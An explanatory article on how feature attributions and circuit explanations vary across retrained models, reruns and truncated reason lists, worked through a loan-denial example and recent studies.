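Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. They call this a conservative lower bound because the survey had only 32% statistical power at its 10% threshold, so it would have missed about two-thirds of the instability of that size. The 68% is a share of datasets, whereas the 10% to 12% that Spieker and colleagues found is a share of comparisons between models. Both results can be right if many datasets have some unstable features but the top feature usually stays the same.

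The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. Its central theorem is simple enough to check by hand, and they also verified it with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This verification shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. The theorem assumes only that two good models order the features differently, while the paper's numerical predictions assume much more.

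One of these predictions concerns gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the ratio, so later trees gain less accuracy by splitting on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. They assume, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but they measured between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They say that such formulas give only the order of magnitude.

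### Averaging the attributions

To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's SHAP importance across them, and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. The lender still uses its deployed model for decisions. On simulated data, averaging reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%. The paper's summary gives a figure below 1%, which this comparison does not support. Re-estimating SHAP on a single model did not change this rate, because it reduces only the noise in the SHAP estimate.

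The number of models depends on how close the features are. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one retrained model to the next. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5% or less, the lender needs about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. If income is ahead of the ratio by 0.05 on average and σ is 0.10, 11 models are enough. If income is ahead by only 0.02, it takes 68. For the closest pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order still changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models. A tie may therefore mean only that the lender trained too few models to separate the features, not that they matter equally.

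Training 25 models can take a lot of computation. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only when the order of some features remains unclear. They estimate that this approach would take about 12 models on average.

The average also may not match any actual model. If the lender averages the applicant's contributions over its five retrained models, they add up to +0.03 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.508. None of the five gave that score, and two of them would have approved the loan, even though their contributions are included in the "reasons for denial". Averaging can also hide disagreement. If savings count for a lot in half the models and for almost nothing in the rest, the average will make savings look moderately important in every model. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread beside any average, or how often each feature ranks among the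 most important. A statement such as "Debt was among the four main reasons in 15 of 25 models" is easy to interpret correctly.

### Giving a range for each reason

The lender could instead report a range for each feature's contribution that contains the best model's value, where the best model is the one in the family with the lowest error on all future applicants. The lender can't identify this model, because another model may score slightly better by luck on a limited test set. But if the margin ε is wide enough to allow for that luck, the best model is in the Rashomon set. The range from the smallest to the largest contribution of income across the set must then include the best model's value.

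If the interval for debt runs from +0.15 to +0.35, debt counts against the applicant in every good model, and the letter can safely list it. If the interval for loan purpose runs from −0.05 to +0.20, loan purpose counts against the applicant in some good models and in the applicant's favor in others.

The guarantee holds only if the lender searches the entire set. This is practical for small decision trees and for linear models, whose Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best fit. With neural networks, the lender has only the models it happened to train, and the true range may be wider.

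Collinearity also makes the intervals very wide. Caraker and colleagues show that, in a linear model with two equally scaled features, the amount of credit that can move between them is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.85, the range is 2.6 times as wide as for uncorrelated features, and at 0.99 it is ten times as wide. An interval for income that covers this whole range may be too wide to help the applicant much. They also tested a related rule that leaves two features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. The features it ranked seldom changed places, but it left about 18 of 40 pairs unranked.

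### Making the models agree

Another approach is to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, January 2026) starts from the idea that when two models consistently differ on a group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about that group, and past outcomes can show which.

In the loan example, the method would compare model 3, which gave the applicant 0.55, with model 2, which gave 0.47. Suppose there are 100 past applicants whom model 3 scored more than 0.05 higher than model 2 did. Model 3's average score for them is 0.56 and the average over all the models is 0.51, but only 47% of them defaulted. If model 3 has the larger error on this group, the method lowers its scores. Matching the observed rate would mean lowering them by 0.09, and matching the average of the models would mean lowering them by 0.05. With equal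 weight on each, the method lowers them by 0.07. It keeps this correction only if it reduces the error on the past cases, and then applies it to new applicants on whom the two models differ in the same way. Model 3's score for the applicant falls to 0.48, so model 3 now approves the loan. The method then moves on to other pairs of models.

Haghighat and colleagues tried this with 25 models on each of four datasets, covering income, reoffending, moving house and travel time. They counted two models as disagreeing when their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced the rate of disagreement by between 90.5% and 99.8%, and accuracy was between 0.73% lower and 2.58% higher than when averaging the models' predictions.

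Reconciling the models made them agree more, but it narrowed the gap between their predictions and the outcomes of similar cases by only 1.3% to 5.1%, because comparing models with each other cannot reveal a mistake they all share. The method also does not update the explanations, so the old attribution no longer matches the corrected score, as happens after recalibration. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, which would at least give the lender a single set of reasons to report.

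Singh and Castillo leave the models unchanged and resolve disagreements in the inmate's favour, giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. Compared with a single plain scoring system, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, though this may have little to do with resolving disagreements. About 55% of the releases in the training data ended in reoffending, against 29% in the test data, so the models probably overestimated risk, and almost any rule that lowered the scores would have improved accuracy.

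An advantage of this policy is that the prison can state the exact reasons for each score, because each comes from one simple scoring system, although different inmates' scores may come from different systems. A lender using the same policy would approve the applicant based on model 2's 0.47, and would bear the cost if that model was too lenient.

### Whether only the deployed model counts

The lender might object that other models are irrelevant because only the factors behind the deployed model's denial count. An explanation averaged over 25 models could even mislead the applicant by listing both income and debt-to-income ratio when the deployed model barely used income.

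This is right about which reasons the letter should list. It is also consistent with the theorem, because a ranking that has to be faithful to only one model can also be complete. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining what one model learned and explaining what models of that kind tend to learn. For a particular deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average.

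The objection also weakens another of their claims, that using SHAP to check a model for discrimination amounts to a coin flip when the relevant features are collinear. If retraining changes how much a model relies on postcode, an auditor who finds heavy reliance may be right about the model they examined, and would be wrong only to assume that the same result will hold for the next version.

But an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan is asking about the bank's decision, which included the choice of model. If equally accurate models would have approved the loan, the deployed model's four reasons are only part of the answer. The applicant may also want to know what to change, but someone who spends a year paying down debt because the letter listed it may then be scored by a retrained model that gives debt little weight. Singh and Castillo raise the same problem for inmates, whose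 progress may not lower their scores if an updated model drops the features they have worked on.

The lender can therefore present the reasons as the deployed model's and add that two of five retrained versions would have approved the loan. If retraining changes the order of two reasons, the lender can list both in the letter without ranking them.

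## Checking whether an explanation method repeats its own result

The four reasons in the letter can change when the lender reruns SHAP or LIME, even if the lender keeps its deployed model and that model gives the applicant 0.52 every time.

### Why a second run can differ

LIME estimates its weights from a random set of altered copies, so a new set gives somewhat different weights. SHAP has two sources of randomness. The first is the background sample, often 100 past borrowers. To estimate what the model would predict if the applicant's debt were unknown, the program fills in debt values from this sample and averages the model's outputs, so a different 100 borrowers would give a different average. The program repeats this for many coalitions, which are sets of features it treats as known while filling in the rest. Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, so a program limited to 1,024 has to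 sample them, which is the second source of randomness.

The noise from the background sample is easy to estimate if debt affects the score separately from the other features. Debt's contribution is then its effect for the applicant minus its average effect in the background sample. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds across past borrowers, its average over a sample of 100 borrowers has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Debt's contribution to the applicant's score has the same standard error.

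Debt (+0.25) is the fourth reason in the letter, and recent credit applications (+0.20) are the fifth. If each value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between them averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. The two reasons swap places when the gap falls below zero, which is 0.71 standard deviations below its average and happens in about 24% of runs. Any two runs have a 36% chance of putting the reasons in different orders, and five runs all give the same order only 25% of the time.

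The errors may not be independent, because the program uses the same background borrowers for both features. If borrowers with high debt also tend to have many recent applications, the errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a swap falls to 16%. Using 400 background borrowers halves both errors, which lowers the chance to 8% if the errors are independent.

### How often SHAP changes its reasons

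*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much SHAP explanations vary between repeated runs on real data. The experiments use two random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. One seed controls the training of the model, and changing only that seed shows how much the explanations vary between retrained models. The other controls the background sample, and changing only that seed shows how much they vary for one model. Each seed is varied over five runs, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare for every case.

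Hwang and colleagues tested decision trees, random forests, gradient boosting and two kinds of neural network on four datasets. The table shows their results for one trained FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, with random background samples of 100 people.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature | Cases with more than one top feature in five runs |
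|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes are near the bottom of the top three reasons. On Give Me Some Credit, which covers serious late payment, even the main reason is unreliable for about two-thirds of the people tested.

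The paper compares two lists of the top three features using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the features listed that appear on only one list. If one of the three features changes, the lists contain four different features and share two of them, so the distance is 0.5. The paper also uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

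To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with a random baseline. For rankings, they use the Mallows model, which shuffles a starting ranking so that a result is less probable the more pairs of features it reverses. They chose the amount of shuffling to resemble the variation they had observed, so a distance above the baseline does not establish statistical significance. For the top three, the lowest baseline is below 0.5, the smallest distance a change can produce. Any change therefore exceeds that baseline, and the table reports the share of pairs whose top three differ.

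On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did, but on the two large ones, changing the background seed had the larger effect. The seed did not fully control which coalitions the program sampled, so some of that effect may have come from coalition sampling rather than the background. A lender with tens of thousands of records still has reason to check how much SHAP's explanations vary when the model stays the same before attributing the variation to the model.

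### A small distance can hide a new main reason

Researchers often compare two explanations by their Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Suppose one run assigns +0.38 to card balances and +0.37 to late payment, and another run swaps only those two numbers. The distance is only 0.014, but the main reason for denial is different. If only the savings number changes, from −0.70 to −0.60, the distance is 0.10, about seven times as large, but the main reason stays the same.

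In Hwang and colleagues' main comparisons, the share of pairs above the Euclidean distance baseline rounded to 0% on every dataset. This baseline divides a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. By their formula, its lowest value for ten features is about 0.125, almost a third of the total. That limit is high enough that explanations can stay well below it and still list different reasons.

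Their rankings also ignore whether a feature counts for or against the person. In the loan example, savings and steady income would come first and second. A lender checking its letter should compare only the reasons for denial, since those are what the applicant will read.

### Larger and more stable background samples

On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 people reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the entire training set as the background reduced that share to about zero. Diabetes has only eight features, so the program could also evaluate every coalition.

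K-means can reduce the variation with less computation by replacing the training data with a small set of typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training set in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random samples.

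They don't call this simply an error, because a different background changes the comparison. SHAP then measures the applicant's contributions against typical cases instead of actual borrowers. But a lender that intends to compare the applicant with its actual borrowers would get the wrong reasons, and repeating the run would not reveal the problem.

### Whether confident predictions have stable explanations

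One applicant in the German Credit data had a 0.94 predicted probability of being a bad credit risk. Across five runs of the explanation method, six different features appeared in this applicant's top three, and none appeared in more than three runs. This much variation was extreme; for the median applicant, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with those for uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but they also varied for confident ones. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had explanations that varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. A possible reason is that all the feature contributions were small and close together, so a little noise could reorder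 them.

This may seem to contradict the March 2026 results of Mikriukov and colleagues, who found that explanations were more stable when epistemic uncertainty was low. In another of their tests with noisy inputs, they sorted cases into three equal groups by how much the trees in a random forest disagreed. Stability was highest in the low-uncertainty group, a little lower in the middle group and much lower in the high-uncertainty group.

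The two results don't conflict because the studies measured different things:

| | Hwang and colleagues | Mikriukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What might predict stability | Predicted probability | Disagreement among models |
| What changed between explanations | The random sample used by SHAP | The input itself |
| What they compared | Mainly the top features | The order of all features |

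Models can all agree on an applicant's score of 0.94 even when several reasons for it are almost equal in size. Small changes to the application might barely affect the exact SHAP values, while a noisy estimate of those values changes the order of the reasons from run to run. Neither study tests whether epistemic uncertainty predicts these changes between runs.

Epistemic uncertainty also predicts an explanation's stability less well on some data. Mikriukov and colleagues counted an explanation as stable if its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.7. After they dropped the most uncertain half of the cases, 99.6% of the remaining explanations were stable for dry beans but only 73.5% for wine. With LIME and a neural network, dropping the uncertain wine cases lowered average stability from 0.747 to 0.725. A lender can use epistemic uncertainty to decide which applicants need extra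 checks, but low uncertainty doesn't justify skipping the reruns.

### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Repeating a run is one way to see the noise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate it from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, work as follows:

1. The program runs the model on altered copies of the case and weights them. BayesLIME uses LIME's weights, while BayesSHAP uses SHAP's own, which depend on how many features are present.
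2. It fits a linear model y = φ·z + ε, where z describes the copy, φ holds the features' contributions and ε is the error. Copies with less weight can have larger errors.
3. It starts with a deliberately vague assumption about φ and updates it with the recorded outputs. This gives a probability distribution for every contribution.
4. It reports the average of each distribution with a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the contribution with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

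With the same weights, the averages equal the numbers that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP (the general-purpose version of SHAP) would give, and the interval is the new information. If debt is +0.25 and recent credit applications are +0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05, the intervals are roughly 0.15 to 0.35 and 0.10 to 0.30. The lender can see from the overlap that the order is doubtful. If the errors are independent, the probability that debt ranks above recent credit applications is 76% under these distributions.

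To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and checked whether they contained the result from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%. On German Credit, BayesSHAP's figure was 89.6%, so about one interval in ten missed the result, twice as many as intended.

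This tests only the error from using too few copies. Suppose high debt counts heavily against applicants with low savings and hardly at all against those with high savings. A linear model has to give debt one weight, which may describe neither group. Using more copies narrows the interval around that weight, even if the linear model fits poorly. The methods separately measure how badly the linear model fits, so the lender should check that measure as well as the interval.

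The intervals also don't show what the contributions would be in another equally accurate model. If the program uses the same background sample throughout, the intervals leave out the differences that another sample would cause.

An advantage of this approach is that the lender can estimate how much more computation it needs. After a first batch of S copies, the number of additional copies is about

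G = 4s² / (π̄ (W/z)²) − S.

Here s² is the weighted squared error of the first fit, π̄ is the average weight of the copies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. W is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, although Slack and colleagues call it the interval's width. If S is 200, s² is 0.05, π̄ is 0.5 and W is 0.05, the program needs about 415 more copies. Halving W multiplies the total by four, from about 615 to about 2,460. In tests on images of the digit 4, the estimated number of copies ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required.

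### Choosing more informative copies

Chugh, Prasad and Shah try to get more information from each copy. Their method, EAGLE, appears in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026). It starts with 10 altered copies and fits the same kind of Bayesian linear model. It then generates 1,000 candidates and scores each one by

closeness to the original × zᵀVz,

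where V describes the remaining uncertainty about the contributions. The second factor is large when a candidate would help to settle contributions that are still doubtful. The program runs the model on the 10 candidates with the highest scores, fits the linear model again and repeats the process until it has used 500 copies. Chugh and colleagues prove that choosing the highest score maximises the expected information gain at each step.

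The Jaccard index measures how similar the top five features are across repeated runs, where 1 means identical lists. On German Credit, EAGLE scored 0.775, LIME 0.645 and BayesLIME 0.631. BayesLIME's intervals describe the noise, but its top five features were no more repeatable than LIME's. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model, did better than EAGLE on a reoffending dataset, and GLIME, which samples copies closer to the original, did better on ImageNet photographs.

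EAGLE also takes longer per copy than LIME. On the reoffending data, an explanation from 500 copies took 8.16 seconds with EAGLE, 14.56 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. A lender with a fast credit model could run LIME about 70 times in the time EAGLE takes to run once, so the lender would probably do better to draw many more random copies. Careful selection is more useful when each call to the model is slow or expensive, but it doesn't fix a linear model that fits badly.

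### When the explanation is a circuit

LIME and SHAP explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs. For neural networks, including language models, researchers may instead explain a particular behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces it. To find a circuit, they run the network on a normal input and on a corrupted version. They then replace the signal on one connection at a time with its value from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this over many inputs and keep the connections with the largest average effects.

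Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how repeatable an explanation method's results are. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was about half the average effect. The usual shortcut, which estimates the effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the average.

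They then drew 100 new datasets from the original by bootstrap resampling, which picks examples at random and allows repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three small language models and three simple language tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave more similar circuits, with an index of 0.799.

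The choice of method could matter even more. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one method produced a nine-connection circuit that shared only one connection with the typical six-connection circuit. Neither was a good explanation, because each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. The circuits from resampled data also had a high average error, at 44%. Some of the variation may therefore come from circuits that never captured the behaviour well.

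*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), released in February, offers a guarantee against small changes in the dataset. The method deletes examples at random, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold τ and rejects it if the share that exclude it is above τ. Otherwise it makes no decision and leaves the component out of the circuit. If the method deletes each example with probability p, its decisions about the other components hold for any

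r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions, up to a small chance of error from estimating the votes. The brackets mean rounding down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers five changes, but each search uses only about a tenth of the examples. With p = 0.5, it doesn't cover even one change. Bootstrap resampling leaves out about 37% of the original examples, or roughly 184 out of 500, so the guarantee covers far too few changes to rule out the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. The guarantee also can't show that a stable circuit is faithful. But Anani and colleagues report that their circuits were up to 56% more accurate and had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones, which suggests that unstable components are often unnecessary.

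Different circuits may also amount to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers kept the task the same but used words (strictly, tokens) that were more or less common in the training data, and repeated each search three times.

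The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found for one group worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The model's internal signals were also interchangeable between groups. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished them.

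This is good evidence that differences in structure don't prove differences in mechanism, at least for simple copying. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement supported this. The study did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, and it could miss differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The study also doesn't show that the differences Méloux and colleagues found were harmless, since many of their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Researchers can test this by running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

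A researcher who wants to know how a network copies text may accept any of several interchangeable circuits. Interchangeable lists of reasons are less useful to a loan applicant, who might pay down debt after reading one list and make fewer credit applications after reading another.

### How many reruns to make

The lender should first remove as much randomness as it can. With twelve features, it can have SHAP evaluate all 4,096 coalitions, and if the model is fast, it can also use a large, fixed background sample. SHAP then gives the same result every time, but the lender still has to check whether another reasonable background would change the reasons.

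If the sampling has to stay random, 20 runs are a reasonable starting point. Five are too few for a firm conclusion, because a reason that drops off the list in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in all five. With 20 runs, a reason that drops off in 14% of runs has the same 5% chance of appearing in all of them. On Give Me Some Credit, with 100 background people and 1,024 coalitions, a run by Hwang and colleagues took about 10 seconds per person, so 20 runs would take just over three minutes per person.

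The lender can then proceed as follows:

1. Keep the model and the application fixed, and change every random seed between runs.
2. Average each feature's contribution over the 20 runs, and choose the reasons from the averages.
3. For any two reasons whose order matters, find the standard deviation of the gap between them across runs and divide it by √20. If the average gap is less than 1.64 times the result, report a tie or make more runs.
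4. Record the number of runs, the background sample, the number of coalitions or altered copies, the range of each contribution, and how often each feature was among the listed reasons.

The average gap between debt and recent credit applications is 0.05, and its standard error after 20 runs is 0.071/√20 = 0.016. The chance that the averages are in the wrong order is below 0.1%, so the lender can list debt fourth. If the gap were only 0.02, the lender would need about 34 runs, according to the formula for averaging over retrained models. The record might show that card balances and late payment were among the top four reasons for denial in all 20 runs, credit history in 19, debt in 16 and recent credit applications in 5.

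Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap resamples and an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. They describe this threshold as tentative. A report should also give the circuit's error on the task and the results of testing it on the other circuits' inputs, because the index alone doesn't show whether two different circuits do the same thing.

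## Cutting an explanation to a few reasons and measuring the loss

Even if the lender keeps one model and computes all twelve contributions exactly, it still has to choose which ones to include in the letter.

The four reasons in the letter add up to 1.30 in log-odds, which is 68% of the 1.90 that pushed towards denial. The letter lists none of the reasons for approval, which add up to 1.22. If the letter gave the numbers, a reader who added the four reasons to the baseline of −0.60 would get 0.70, or a 0.67 probability of denial. The model's score was 0.52, so a near tie would look like a fairly clear denial.

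Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in having average savings and an average income record, which add nothing to the score. This applicant's log-odds are 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, but the letter would be the same.

Choosing the four largest contributions regardless of sign (savings, steady income, card balances and late payment) would be worse. They give a probability of 0.26, so the reader would expect an approval. Adding savings to the letter's four reasons gives 0.50, which is much closer. Card balances, loan amount, loan term and loan purpose also come close, at 0.51, but only by luck, because the contributions left out, including the two largest, nearly cancel.

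### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers have standard tests for short lists of reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 for models that classify text. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to the outcome it predicted, and R the list of features in the explanation. Then

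sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the features in R),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the features in R).

A low sufficiency value is good because it means the listed features support the prediction without the rest, and a high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the prediction weakens when the listed features are removed. Testers of text models delete words, but the lender can set each omitted feature to its baseline so that it contributes nothing.

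| Features listed | Score from these alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four reasons in the letter | 0.67 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| The four reasons and savings | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| All ten features that pushed towards denial | 0.79 | −0.27 | 0.38 |
| All twelve features | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The letter does better on both tests than the complete list of twelve. Adding savings to the letter brings the reader much closer to the true score but makes both results worse. An explanation does best when it lists everything that counted against the applicant and nothing that counted in their favour. A lender that chose its explanations by these tests would systematically hide how close its borderline decisions were.

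The tests don't reveal the problem afterwards either. For the applicant at 0.79, the same four reasons have a comprehensiveness of 0.29 and a sufficiency of 0.12. The letter therefore scores the same on comprehensiveness for both applicants, and better on sufficiency for the one it misleads.

Ignoring the sign of the sufficiency value fixes part of this. The letter's error is then 0.15, compared with 0.02 when savings are added. PGU, another criterion that Shanklin and colleagues examine, works similarly. It randomly changes the features outside the list and measures how far the score moves in either direction.

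### Each test checks a different claim

Shanklin and colleagues also give an example in which three tests each rank a different explanation of the same prediction highest. The third test, explanation infidelity, applies to numerical attributions. It changes the input, compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the actual change, and averages the squared error.

The example has four features, A to D, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Three explanations rank the features differently, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the top two features from each.

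| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that ranks A and B highest gives exactly the numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B alone produce a score of only 1. B and C produce 7, the highest of the three pairs, and removing C and D lowers the score the most. There is no measurement error, and adding a feature never lowers the score. The best pair differs between measures because a feature's effect depends on which other features are present.

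Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but the meaning of a bare list of reasons is unclear. It could mean that the decision depended on these features, or that these features were enough to produce it. An attribution could also be a prediction of how the score would change. They argue that evaluators should choose the test that matches the explanation's use and justify the choice.

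This seems right. The denial did depend on the four reasons, since the score falls to 0.23 without them, and they were enough to produce a denial against an average background. But someone reading the letter is still likely to conclude, wrongly, that the case wasn't close. To check for this, the lender has to compare the margin implied by the list, which is 0.70 in log-odds, with the actual margin of 0.08.

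### Trading length against accuracy

Instead of fixing the number of reasons in advance, the lender could let it depend on how much accuracy each extra reason adds. LIME's objective has room for this. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, G is a family of simple models, and L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x. The weights πₓ make closer copies count more, and Ω penalizes complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that. With K = 4, the explanation can't include a fifth reason, however much it would improve the imitation.

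They kept K constant but note that it could vary from case to case. They also suggest estimating the remaining error and showing it to the user. A lender could do both by allowing more reasons near the threshold and recording the error for every letter.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrow a formulation from lossy compression, where a smaller file means a less accurate copy. They keep the features in a set S and fill in all the others at random. The distortion is half the expected squared change in the model's score:

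D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where Φ is the model and y is the randomly completed case. The rate is the size of the smallest set that keeps distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}.

Random filling helps detect lists that match the score by luck. Distortion equals half the squared gap between the true score and the average score, plus half the variance. Suppose the true score is 0.52, and keeping card balances and the three loan details gives an average of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.20, because savings, income and the rest vary so much between borrowers. The distortion is ½(0.01² + 0.20²), or about 0.020. Another list that gives an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a distortion of 0.0017, even though its average is further from the true score.

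Finding the smallest set is hard because the program has to search through the possible sets and, for each one, work out how often random completions preserve the decision. Macdonald and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

An approximate answer is hard to guarantee too. With d features, listing all of them gives a set at most d times as large as necessary. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, with 10,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000.

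The proof builds a classifier around a standard hard problem, which is deciding whether any setting of the inputs makes a logical formula true. The classifier outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if every input in a long block is switched on. If some setting makes the formula true, fixing a short list of inputs almost guarantees a "yes"; otherwise, the list has to include nearly the whole block. A fast method that could reliably distinguish these two cases would therefore also solve the hard problem.

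These are worst cases. The lender's twelve features give only 495 possible lists of four, so it can try them all. For image networks, Macdonald and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice of features with relevance scores between 0 and 1, and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the total relevance. They report better results than established methods on two image datasets, especially for short explanations. However, their approach is not guaranteed to find the shortest explanation.

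### How much a small loss of certainty saves

When the model outputs only "deny" or "approve", limiting the distortion is the same as requiring a minimum probability that the decision stays the same when the missing features are filled in at random. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, call this probability the same-decision probability. They draw the missing features from a learned model of the data, so that the completed cases resemble real ones.

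Some older methods require an explanation to have a same-decision probability of 1, meaning that no possible values of the omitted features could change the decision. Wang and colleagues compared such explanations with shorter ones, using a model that made a yes-or-no prediction about each person from eleven features in census data.

| Features kept | Average same-decision probability | Standard deviation across people |
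|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 4.3 on average | 1 | 0 |

Accepting 95% instead of certainty shortens the explanation from 39% of the features to 18%. Some explanations are poor despite the average, especially among those with a single feature.

The estimated probability also depends on how a method fills in the missing features. Wang and colleagues tested Anchors, an established method that estimates the same probability from altered copies of the case, on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. They set it to find explanations with a probability of 0.95. When they filled in the remaining pixels realistically, the average was only 0.66, compared with 0.86 for their own explanations of the same size.

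One weakness of the same-decision probability is that it describes other borrowers with the loan applicant's four problems, most of whom lack the applicant's savings and steady income. Suppose the log-odds among these past borrowers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.70. The model would then deny 84% of them, so the four reasons would have a same-decision probability of 84%.

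Wang and colleagues point out that the measure can't distinguish a score just above the threshold from a score of 0.99. They therefore look for the list of at most k features that gives the highest expected score. This also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability of

(EP − T)/(U − T),

where EP is the expected score, T is the threshold and U is the highest score possible with the listed features fixed. If these are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95, the same-decision probability is above 67%.

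But under Wang and colleagues' method, a higher expected score counts as better even when it exceeds the actual score. If the lender's features are independent, the four that maximise the expected log-odds are the four in the letter. The method solves the problem of lists that give the decision weak support, but the applicant's list makes the support look too strong.

### Reasons that work only together

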